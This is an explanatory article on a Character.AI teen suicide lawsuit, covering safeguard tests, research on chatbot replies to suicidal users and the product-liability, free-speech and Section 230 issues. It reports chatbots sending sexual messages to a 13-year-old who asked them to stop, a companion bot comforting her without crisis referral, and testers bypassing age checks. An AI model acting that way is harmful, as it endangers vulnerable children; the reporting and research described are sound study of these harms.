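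60 Minutes ran a smaller test in December 2025, after the ban took effect. Its staff found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version of the app. When they told a chatbot they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They closed it and kept chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress.

The program did not report how many attempts its testers made, so its test shows that a user could get past both safeguards but not how often children did. The testers were also adults, so a system that estimates age from behavior might have classified them correctly, and it might have identified a 13-year-old after a few days of chatting. Kentucky alleged a month later that children could still get in with a fake birthdate. The pop-up result is harder to discount, because anyone can close a notice.

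### Whether the later changes help the parents' case

Montoya told CBS News that her daughter would be alive if Character.AI had developed proper controls. She and Peralta saw the later features as proof that the company could have built a safer app. They are surely right about the crisis pop-up, since other large platforms already had something similar. The teen model also seems to have been practical, since the company told Axios in December 2024 that it had developed the model in the previous month.

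The changes are not an admission that the 2023 app was defective. Companies improve products for many reasons, and Character.AI said it ended teen chats after considering news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies are not afraid to make such improvements. Plaintiffs can still use the improvement to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

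The company could also have said that in 2023 nobody knew enough about the effects of long conversations with chatbots to justify banning teenagers from them. That is a decent defense to a claim that it was negligent not to ban them, but a poor one for not having the pop-up, because anyone could have expected without new research that some users of a chatbot offering friendship would tell it they were suicidal.

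The test results weaken the company's claims about its safety program, but they also make it harder for the parents to argue that any one of these features would have saved Juliana. Montoya thought the pop-up did not go far enough. She wanted the company to bring in a human whenever a user mentioned suicide, and none of the changes the company announced through November 2025 did that.

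## Whether the chatbot contributed to her death

Juliana told a Character.AI chatbot dozens of times that she was thinking of suicide, and nobody who could have helped her saw those messages while she was alive. It is much less certain that the app made her suicidal or worsened a crisis that had begun for other reasons. She had other troubles in the same months, and her parents settled before any expert testified about her death.

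### What Juliana told Hero

Juliana used the name Kin in the app. Her roughly 300 pages of chats with Hero begin with friends and schoolwork. Montoya told CBS News that Juliana later wrote that she wanted to die, couldn't keep going and was crying herself to sleep. Gold reports that, according to the complaint, Juliana wrote in October 2023 that she was going to write a suicide letter.

60 Minutes reported that Peralta told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. Montoya told Colorado legislators that it was "over 52 times," according to Colorado Newsline. The figures are compatible, and the small gap probably comes from how the statements were counted, since several messages in one evening could count as one statement or several.

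Both numbers also roughly fit the complaint's phrase "almost daily." Fifty-five statements over three months average about four a week, and they must have been more frequent toward the end because the early chats were about other things.

### How Hero replied

Hero answered with sympathy. When Juliana felt left out by her friends, it promised never to leave her out and told her, "You're a good friend and you don't deserve to be ignored." The Washington Post found that Hero's tone stayed optimistic as her messages became darker. When she wrote about the suicide letter, Hero told her to "stop right there," said it knew things were rough, and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I."

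The chatbot gave Juliana some sound advice, suggesting that she tell people in her life how she felt and encouraging her to go to her therapy appointment. Montoya's testimony that it "never offered help" is therefore a little too strong, but she seems to be right that it never offered a resource or alerted anyone. None of the reporters who read the chats mentions a helpline number, and the app had no crisis pop-up until a year later.

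The offer to work through things together is the most troubling of the published replies, because Hero could do nothing for Juliana outside the chat, whereas a friend might have called her mother. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist and the chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that chatbots should steer a suicidal user toward crisis lines, professionals or trusted adults. She said that in some publicized cases the software seemed to put empathy and the "specialness" of the relationship ahead of "the person staying alive." Hero met part of Moutier's standard by pointing Juliana to a professional and to people she knew, but it also presented itself as her partner in getting through the crisis, which is close to what Moutier was criticizing.

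In the 2025 study *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists criticized replies much like Hero's. They reviewed how seven chatbots answered a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts, and considered open-ended pleas such as "please don't do that" unhelpful. They also faulted the chatbots for giving too little direction, not assessing the risk, and not connecting the user to crisis services. Only three gave a phone number, including a Character.AI bot that suggested a suicide prevention hotline two messages after the user disclosed the thoughts. Hero's published answer to the message about the letter has the same faults. It pleads with Juliana and comforts her, but doesn't ask whether she is safe or has a plan.

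The public has seen only a few of Hero's messages, however. Reporters chose the most telling lines, and the parents' lawyers chose the screenshots in the complaint. The full 300 pages of chats might make Hero's responses look better or worse than these excerpts do.

### The sexual conversations with other characters

Montoya told 60 Minutes that Juliana had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 chatbots and had not started any of them. Montoya told NPR that Juliana at first replied with things like "I don't know" and "I'd like it if you stopped." Later she looked up some of the terms the bots had used and began to reciprocate.

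Reporters have, with good reason, published little of these chats, so the account of who began them comes mainly from Montoya and her lawyers. Their account is plausible because ParentsTogether Action's researchers later received many sexual replies on accounts registered to children. Juliana's eventual participation would not count for much in the company's favor. Montoya compared the process to grooming by an adult, which is meant to get the child to participate.

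Montoya believes these conversations led to Juliana's suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that her daughter's struggles "were really a degree of shame and embarrassment" about what had happened. If Juliana told Hero that she was ashamed of the sexual chats, as her mother's testimony suggests, and that she wanted to die because of them, her messages would be the most direct evidence that the app had harmed her, because they would be her own account, written before anyone thought of suing.

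But the reporters who read the chats with Hero describe trouble with friends and school and don't mention shame. They may have left it out, since they were summarizing hundreds of pages in a few sentences. Anyone with the dated messages from all the characters could check whether the sexual conversations came before the suicidal thoughts, and whether Juliana connected the two.

### The phrase in the notebooks

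Juliana and Sewell Setzer both wrote "I will shift" over and over in their notebooks. In some online forums, "reality shifting" means moving one's consciousness into another reality, often a fictional world. Tangermann's *Two Teens Allegedly Killed by AI Wrote the Same Eerie Phrase* reports that the subject came up repeatedly in Juliana's chats with Hero. In one message, Hero said it liked to imagine other versions of the two of them "living some awesome life in a completely different world."

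Juliana's parents conceded in the complaint that she may have learned the term elsewhere, but alleged that Hero "reinforced and encouraged" the idea. The message about other worlds somewhat supports this allegation. But the phrase is weak evidence about her death. Tangermann quotes a Reddit user recommending the same words in 2019, two years before Character.AI existed, so both teenagers could have learned them from the forums. He also describes a forum where many people recount their own shifts, which suggests that someone can write the phrase without wanting to die.

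### Whether the company missed a chance to prevent her death

People who say the chatbot contributed to Juliana's death may mean that it caused her death, worsened her condition, or missed a chance to save her. The evidence is strongest for the missed chance. To prove it, her parents would have needed to show that the company could have noticed her messages and responded usefully, and that this would probably have helped.

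Juliana's statements about suicide would have been easy to notice because they were open and repeated. Even a filter that looked for a few phrases would have caught many of them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that chatbots in general handle open statements about suicide much better than hints or warning signs scattered across many messages. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people in crisis by text message.

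Even recent chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote the 106 underlying scenarios, one AI model played the teenager, and another judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria. When the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to focus on safety, the failure rate fell to 24.9%, but the rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk was still 52%. Character.AI could reasonably have said that in 2023 nobody knew how to build a chatbot that recognizes such signs, but that wouldn't excuse a failure to respond properly to a child who says outright that she is going to write a suicide letter.

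Companion chatbots have done worse than general-purpose ones in direct comparisons. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as an adolescent in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

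| Rating by the pediatricians | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Reply fully appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Reply fully empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Recognized the need for more urgent care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The sample is small, and only some of the conversations were about suicide, though the ratings were similar across the three emergencies. The gap in referrals is too large to be due to chance.

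In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of Character.AI bot (a best friend, a therapist and a bully), the companion app Replika, and four general-purpose chatbots. The researchers, most of them at Singapore's media and technology regulator, had an AI model play six suicidal users, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The user was thinking about suicide in half of the 960 conversations and planning it in the other half.

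The companion apps often responded without judgment, but their rate of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Depending on the bot, the Character.AI bots fully recognized the crisis in 62% to 88% of conversations with users who were thinking about suicide, but in only 17% to 28% of those with users who were planning it. A bot's warmth was a poor indicator of its safety. The best-friend bot, which was most like Hero, averaged 10.6 harmful behaviors per conversation with users who were thinking about suicide and 21.2 with those who were planning it.

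These figures describe the app in mid-2026, almost three years after Juliana died, and an AI model judged the replies. The invented users lived in Singapore and sometimes wrote in its local English. The scores were based on what the chatbots wrote, so they may not account for a separate notice such as the crisis pop-up. Still, Hero's published replies fit part of the pattern, because they are kind and contain no crisis referral. They don't resemble the worst behavior in the test, in which companion apps encouraged a user's plans or gave out dangerous information.

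It is harder to show that a better response would have saved her. Giving her a helpline number might well have made no difference. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the crisis services that chatbots recommend. In one study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

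Telling Juliana's parents would have been far more promising. Montoya had already booked a therapist because of much milder signs, so she would almost certainly have acted at once if she had known about the suicide letter. Juliana wrote about the letter in October and died on November 8, so her parents would have had at least eight days to act. When a young person is at high risk, clinicians commonly assess the danger, connect the patient with emergency services and encourage contact with parents. These steps do not guarantee survival. Zuromski and colleagues note that dialectical behavior therapy, a structured form of talk therapy, has reduced suicidal thoughts in young people, but that the evidence for most other psychological treatments is weak. Even so, Juliana's chances would surely have been better if her parents had known and been watching over her.

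Juliana might never have confided in a chatbot that reported to her parents. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often keep things from health providers because they fear their parents will find out. But she would then have been no worse off than she was with Hero, which alerted nobody to what she told it, and she might have confided in a person instead. Benjamin Buck, a psychiatry professor at the University of North Carolina, told Parvez that human clinicians have "specific responsibilities" and can be held to account, while AI "can mimic the tone of care" without taking on its obligations. A school counselor who was told the same things would have had to act on them, even if doing so lost Juliana's trust.

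### Whether the app made her worse

To show that the app made Juliana worse, her parents would have needed evidence of how she was doing before August 2023, evidence that she declined afterwards, and a reason to think the app caused the decline. They have provided the first two themselves. They say she had mild anxiety but was doing well, and that within a few months of downloading the app she was withdrawn and her grades had fallen. Montoya told CBS News that she attributes "the sharp decline in her mental health" to Character.AI.

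The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to her death, but also with other explanations. Juliana was starting eighth grade and felt left out by her friends, and either could trouble a 13-year-old who was already anxious. The press accounts don't give dates for her Discord and TikTok posts about her mental health. If she wrote any of them before August, her distress began before she had the app.

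Juliana first talked to Hero about conflicts with friends and later about suicide, which seems to show a decline. But Zuromski and colleagues point out that adolescents tend to disclose suicidal thoughts gradually, so she may have had such thoughts from the beginning and waited until she trusted Hero before mentioning them.

Distress can also lead to heavy chatbot use, rather than result from it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. People turned to it for company and escape. This closely resembles Juliana's situation, since she was anxious and her friends were leaving her out. But it doesn't rule out that the app contributed to her death, because a child can start using a chatbot out of loneliness and then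 become lonelier by using it.

Montoya thinks this is what happened. She told CBS News that she would like to think Juliana, without the app, would still have come to her for help as she used to. This is partly hope, as she acknowledges, but it is also evidence that Juliana used to confide in her. Zuromski and colleagues describe the same danger in general terms, as a risk for researchers to study rather than an established effect. A chatbot's empathy could persuade a young person that she is already getting enough help, so she puts off asking for more while her condition worsens.

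Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told 60 Minutes that chatbots' flattery plays into "brain vulnerabilities" in children, who badly want a relationship that validates them. He was speaking about children in general, and the program doesn't report that he had examined Juliana's chats.

Some research suggests that chatbots can do harm even when nobody has designed the character to be malicious. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested two popular Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided the many with openly toxic personalities. They classed 35.7% of the characters' replies as harmful across 1,586 exchanges with nine invented users. Because both characters were romantic partners, the result may apply more to the bots that drew Juliana into sexual conversations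 than to Hero.

The 2026 review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts, and 14.7% said that one had encouraged self-harm. Younger teenagers reported both more often. Nobody checked these reports against the teenagers' chats. In the published messages, Hero never encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it told Juliana to stop thinking that way.

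In a study of adult students who used an AI companion, however, 3% said it had kept them from attempting suicide. Hero may have helped Juliana through some bad evenings, and she might have died sooner without it. The published chats don't rule this out. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their suicide risk rose or fell, so researchers don't yet know how chatbots affect an average teenager's risk, let alone how Hero affected Juliana's.

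The sexual conversations are the best reason to think that the app made Juliana worse. If Montoya describes them accurately, several chatbots sent sexual messages to a 13-year-old who had asked them to stop. Her trouble with friends cannot explain those messages, which would very likely have harmed her. The chats with Hero are more ambiguous, because the same replies that may have kept her from asking for help also included advice to ask for it.

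### Whether the app caused her death

Juliana's parents alleged in their complaint that the app caused her death, meaning that she would probably have lived if she had never downloaded it. They wrote that the chatbots' abuses had ended in "severe mental health harms, trauma, and death."

Nobody has published a message in which the chatbot urged Juliana to kill herself, which would be the clearest proof that it contributed to her death. Megan Garcia, by contrast, says that a chatbot encouraged her son to end his life. Montoya describes Hero's replies as pep talks, and compared confiding in it to "telling the wall." That comparison implies that Hero was passive, which fits her complaint that nobody was listening much better than it fits the claim that the chatbot killed her daughter.

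The other way the chatbot could have contributed is through the sexual conversations, which Montoya believes caused Juliana shame. This theory is reasonable, and if it is right, the app was the source of Juliana's crisis, not just the place where she described it. But it depends on messages that only the family, the lawyers and perhaps a few reporters have read. It would also have to account for the trouble with friends, which Juliana was writing about before she told Hero that she wanted to die.

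The "romantic" chat that police found open on her phone could matter more than any of this, but 60 Minutes doesn't name the character or describe the last messages. The messages might show that Juliana was talking to a chatbot shortly before she died and what it wrote back, or they might have nothing to do with her death.

Specialists sometimes reconstruct a suicide through a psychological autopsy, in which they study the person's records and interview people who knew them. Liao and colleagues based their invented users on such a study from Singapore, which concluded that suicide rarely has a single cause. An expert doing the same for Juliana would want her complete chats in order, the dates of her social media posts, her school records, and interviews with the friends she felt had left her out. Both sides would probably have hired such an expert before a trial.

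## Whether a chatbot is a product or speech, and whether Google shares liability

Before a jury could hear the case, the Colorado court would have had to decide whether the law Juliana's parents relied on applies to chatbots. Character.AI could have argued that its app is a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protects whatever its chatbots write. It might also have invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Google could have argued that it did not make the app. The suit settled before the judge ruled on any of this, so the best guide is a May 2025 ruling in Garcia, a Florida suit against the same five defendants.

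### The ruling in the Garcia suit

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando. She alleged that her son Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, became attached to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, quit his basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, less than four months after Juliana.

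The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), she let nearly every claim go forward. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

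| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | The app counts as a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se (negligence shown by breaking a protective law) | Survived | Neither side properly argued whether the sexual chats broke a Florida child protection law |
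| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | It was too early to say that access to the app was fair payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother |

The wrongful death claim also survived, though Conway did not discuss it separately.

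Juliana's parents also made the claim that failed in Florida, and it might have lasted longer in Colorado because Conway took both of her reasons for rejecting it from cases on Florida law. Her second reason is also a little odd, since Garcia was suing for her son's estate as well as for herself, as the law professor Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Juliana's parents could have argued that they were bringing their daughter's own claim, over conduct aimed at her.

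Conway postponed a decision on whether a Florida court had power over Shazeer and De Freitas personally. Garcia conceded that the founders' own links to Florida were not enough, but argued that they and their company were in effect the same. The judge gave her time to look for evidence and allowed the founders to renew their motions after 90 days, which they did. Garcia told senators in September 2025 that her lawyers had cited messages from Sewell's last minutes in opposing the renewed motions. She had still not seen those messages, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Juliana's parents might have faced the same dispute with the founders in Colorado, but they had their daughter's chats from her phone.

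Conway's ruling did not bind the Colorado court, because federal trial judges' decisions do not bind one another, and appeals from Colorado and Florida go to different courts. She also applied Florida law to product liability and negligence, while the judge in Denver would have applied Colorado law. The First Amendment is the same in both states, so her reasoning on it could have carried more weight, but she declined to decide that question.

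### Whether the app is a product

Strict liability covers defective products, and the legal guide that Florida courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Character.AI's best argument was that its app is not this kind of product, because people use it for conversation and courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Conway cited two cases in which courts refused to apply strict liability, one in which a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son and another over *Dungeons & Dragons*. The rule makes sense because, if a book were a product in this sense, its publisher would have to pay for harm that a reader did after reading it, however careful the publisher had been.

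The families answered that their complaint was about how the company built the app, not about an idea it conveyed. A company designs an app, distributes it to millions of people and can fix a fault for all of them at once, much as a carmaker can. In a case that Conway discussed, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone. The injured person claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver, and that claim did not depend on anything the app expressed.

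Conway held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She treated the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content as matters of design. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. But she added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects," so much of the content can still be considered in the case as a result of the design.

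Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app says. He would have held that product liability covers only physical goods. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, since the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. A legal duty to keep children away from sexual content is therefore at least possible.

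His main objection is stronger, but it applies more to some of the alleged defects than to others. A judge could assess the missing crisis pop-up and the timing of the messages urging Juliana to come back without reading what Hero wrote. Hero's pep talks, however, are plainly expression. The chatbots' imitation of a person, which the parents put first, is the hardest feature to classify because the company designed it but it consists entirely of words. A Colorado judge who followed Conway would probably have let the parents proceed with their claims about the missing safeguards and left the argument about human mannerisms for later.

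### Whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes

The speech question had higher stakes because the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Calvert (2026) explains in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that if chatbot output is protected speech, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Juliana's parents would have had almost no chance of meeting that test with Hero's published messages, none of which urged her to harm herself.

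Character.AI could cite many earlier cases in its defense. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, it compared Garcia's suit to one from the 1980s in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. It also compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected. The company based its argument on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, rather than on its own right to speak.

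Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's text.) The company likened chatbots to video games, but in her view it had to show that chatbots also communicate ideas, which is why games are protected. She drew on a 2024 opinion about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has really made an expressive choice when an AI model determines which posts to remove.

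Conway left the company free to argue again, once there was evidence about how the model works, that the output is protected speech. She did not rule that the output is unprotected, though some summaries of her order could give that impression.

Goldman calls the suggestion that there is no speech here "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong." He argues that stringing words together is speech, and that the only sensible question for the court was who was speaking. FIRE, a free speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the output carries the developers' expression because they train and tune the model to produce the replies they want. This seems a better defense than the one Conway rejected, because it identifies the human choice that she could not find.

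A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE therefore asked for an early appeal, as did two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). No appeals court had ruled on the question when the Garcia suit settled.

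Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in the ordinary sense of the word, but that would not have ended the Colorado case. The government can restrict sexual material more for children than for adults, and Juliana's parents alleged that chatbots sent such material to a 13-year-old who had asked them to stop. The absence of a crisis pop-up is also not speech. The free-speech defense would have worked best against the claim that Hero's sympathetic replies deepened her despair, for which the evidence was already thin.

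### Whether Section 230 covers text from the company's own model

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable as publishers of what their users post. The protection does not cover content a company helped create, so the dispute would have been about who created Hero's messages.

Character.AI could have argued that other people created Hero's replies. A user wrote Hero's persona, Juliana's messages prompted each reply, and the model had learned to write from text by other people. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains this kind of defense by comparing a platform to a pipe, whose owner is not responsible for the water that passes through it. According to Reason, Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat a model and the user who prompts it as co-creators.

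Her parents had the stronger argument. No user wrote the sentences that Hero sent to Juliana. Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and that must be broadly right, since a short description of a video game character cannot contain hundreds of pages of replies to a particular child. The co-creation theory fits badly when a user asks the chatbot to stop, and fits best when a user tricks it into saying something harmful.

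According to Fortune (2025), no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, and Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that courts had still not addressed the use of newer AI features. The closest rulings come from the federal court in Northern California. It held in 2024 that a site keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. In *Bouck v. Meta*, in March 2026, it found that a company using AI to enhance advertisements might lose the protection, depending on how much the AI contributed. Hero's replies have a weaker claim to protection than the content in either case, because the AI wrote all of them.

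Conway's order does not mention Section 230. Defendants may have reasons not to invoke it. A radio host sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 because it could win on other grounds, without risking a ruling that exposed the whole industry to liability.

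Section 230 also conflicts with the strongest free speech defense. A company that says a chatbot's words express the company's own choices can hardly also say that somebody else wrote them. Character.AI avoided naming a speaker by relying on its users' right to receive the words. Goldman thinks this left the company able to deny being a publisher in other kinds of cases, but also confused the judge.

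### Other chatbot rulings in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI won the Georgia case in May 2025, two days before the court in Orlando issued Conway's ruling. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the judge found that ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant no reasonable person would have taken the statement as fact. Character.AI also displayed a small notice that everything its characters say is made up, but Garcia called it ineffective, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Such a notice is a good defense against someone who believed a false statement, but it does much less to protect a child who may know that a character is invented and confide in it anyway.

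Most of the later rulings concern procedure. In February 2026, a California judge issued an order coordinating at least nine suits against OpenAI, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026). One was brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the court found that the cases share questions of law and fact, and sent them to San Francisco. The word "product" in the proceeding's title does not mean the judge had decided that ChatGPT is one. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

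Calvert quotes OpenAI as saying in its defense in the Raine case that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines, trusted people and other help more than 100 times. In a similar defense in Colorado, Character.AI could have pointed to Hero's advice about therapy and talking to people, but not to a crisis pop-up.

In another case, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a family's suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a related case continued in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The dispute there was over which court should go first. The product and speech questions have come up in Florida, where OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*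 reports. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The trend through mid-2026 slightly favored families like Juliana's, at least early in a case. Quinn Emanuel observed in April that claims about a system's design and safety features were more likely to get past a motion to dismiss than claims about published content. In July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at that stage. Neither law firm was describing which cases plaintiffs go on to win.

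### The missing crisis pop-up under Colorado law

Juliana's parents could have built a design defect claim on the missing pop-up alone.

They would first have had to show that the claim concerned a product. A pop-up is about the easiest feature to show this for, because it is a function of the app and appears outside the character's replies.

Next they would have had to show that the app was unreasonably dangerous without it. For complex products, Colorado courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, an approach the state's Supreme Court endorsed in 2017 in *Walker v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about a car seat. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive, and how well users can protect themselves. (The Raine family in California relies on a different test, whether ChatGPT was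 as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).)

Nearly all of this favors the parents. The harm is death, and while few users of a companion chatbot will mention suicide on a given day, some certainly will when there are millions of them. A suicidal 13-year-old is in a poor position to protect herself. The only benefit of leaving out the pop-up is an uninterrupted conversation.

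The safer alternative would also have been easy to describe. Large platforms already showed such pop-up notices in 2023, and Character.AI added its own a year later. Colorado law presumes that a product is not defective if it matched the state of the art when it was sold, but it distinguishes the state of the art from usual industry practice. So the company could not have relied only on showing that other companion apps also lacked a pop-up, when the technology was already widely used elsewhere.

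The claim would probably have failed on causation. The parents would have had to persuade a jury that Juliana would more likely than not have lived if the app had shown her the pop-up notice, and there is little evidence that young people follow such referrals. A lawyer would therefore not have relied on the notice alone. A design that also required a parent's permission, or had a person review the most alarming chats, might have alerted her mother. That design would have had a much better chance of saving her, but it would have cost more, and the company could have argued that nobody was offering it in 2023.

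### Google's part in the app

According to Garcia's complaint, as Conway summarized it, Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, Shazeer and De Freitas's conversational model, but encouraged them to stay and keep working on it. They began planning Character.AI while still at Google and left that November. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply Character.AI with cloud computing, including specialized chips, and received a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares.

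On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced the deal that brought its founders back to Google. The deal was worth $2.7 billion and gave Google a non-exclusive license to the startup's model.

Garcia had two main theories of Google's liability. The first treats Google as a component maker, like a company that supplies car parts. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, such a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped build a component into the final product and doing so made the product defective. Google replied that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in the app. Conway agreed that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, that the underlying model "was invented and initially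 built at Google," and that the app could not have run without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient at that stage.

Goldman fears that on this reasoning, any company that lets others build on its AI model could be strictly liable for whatever they make. The worry is reasonable, but it applies less here if the model really did begin at Google and leave with the people who built it. The part of the theory based on chips is weaker, because a company that rents out computers does not normally become the maker of everything its customers run on them.

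The second theory is that Google aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Garcia had to allege that Google gave substantial help and actually knew of the wrongdoing, since carelessness is not enough. Conway found the knowledge in internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers, and the help in cloud services tailored to Character.AI's needs. She contrasted these services with Twitter's, which are open to anyone. Google denied both and said it was only an investor and service provider.

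The evidence that Google knew of the danger looks thin in Juliana's case. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, which is close to what her parents say happened. But a warning about a prototype in 2021 doesn't show that Google knew in autumn 2023 how another company's app was affecting children. As Goldman points out, Google may also have believed that its former engineers had fixed the problem. To win, the parents would have needed documents from 2023 showing what Google knew about the app it was helping to run.

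The $2.7 billion deal adds little to either theory. It came after Juliana's death, so Google could not have used it to supply a component of the app she used or to help Character.AI harm her. It could only be indirect evidence, for example that the two companies were already close or that the app's technology resembled Google's. Conway did not need it for either theory, because she relied on the founders' earlier work and the cloud agreement, which both came before Juliana opened her account.

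The deal matters more to two side issues. Garcia alleged it left behind "a shell of a company," and Conway counted this among the allegations that could support treating the founders and Character.AI as one. Conway also let an unjust enrichment claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that Google had received access to users' data, including Sewell's. She rejected the broader argument that Google owed the family something merely for obtaining models trained on such data. Published summaries of the Montoya suit do not list an unjust enrichment claim, so this part of the ruling might not have helped Juliana's parents.

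Google had a better defense than Character.AI, but a judge who followed Conway would still have kept Google in the case long enough for the parents' lawyers to ask for its records.

### The arbitration dispute in Texas

Arbitration was another way for Character.AI to keep all these questions from a jury. In the Texas suit, the company pressed for it under terms that Jane Doe's son had supposedly accepted at 15, according to her Senate testimony. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100.

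If the terms Juliana accepted in August 2023 had a similar clause, the company could have tried the same argument in Colorado. Her parents could have answered that she was a minor, and minors can generally cancel contracts. According to Conway's order, Garcia had disowned any contract Sewell made with the company. The company could have replied that an arbitrator, not a judge, should decide whether the contract was valid, as such clauses often provide.

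The parents could also have argued that they never agreed to the terms themselves. But in *Allen v. Pacheco* (2003), the Colorado Supreme Court held that an arbitration agreement can cover a wrongful death claim by a relative who never signed it, if the wording is broad enough. That agreement was between a health insurer and an adult, however, and a court might well have hesitated to extend the rule to terms that a 13-year-old accepted on her phone without her parents' knowledge.

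## The settlement, the bankruptcy and what they left undecided

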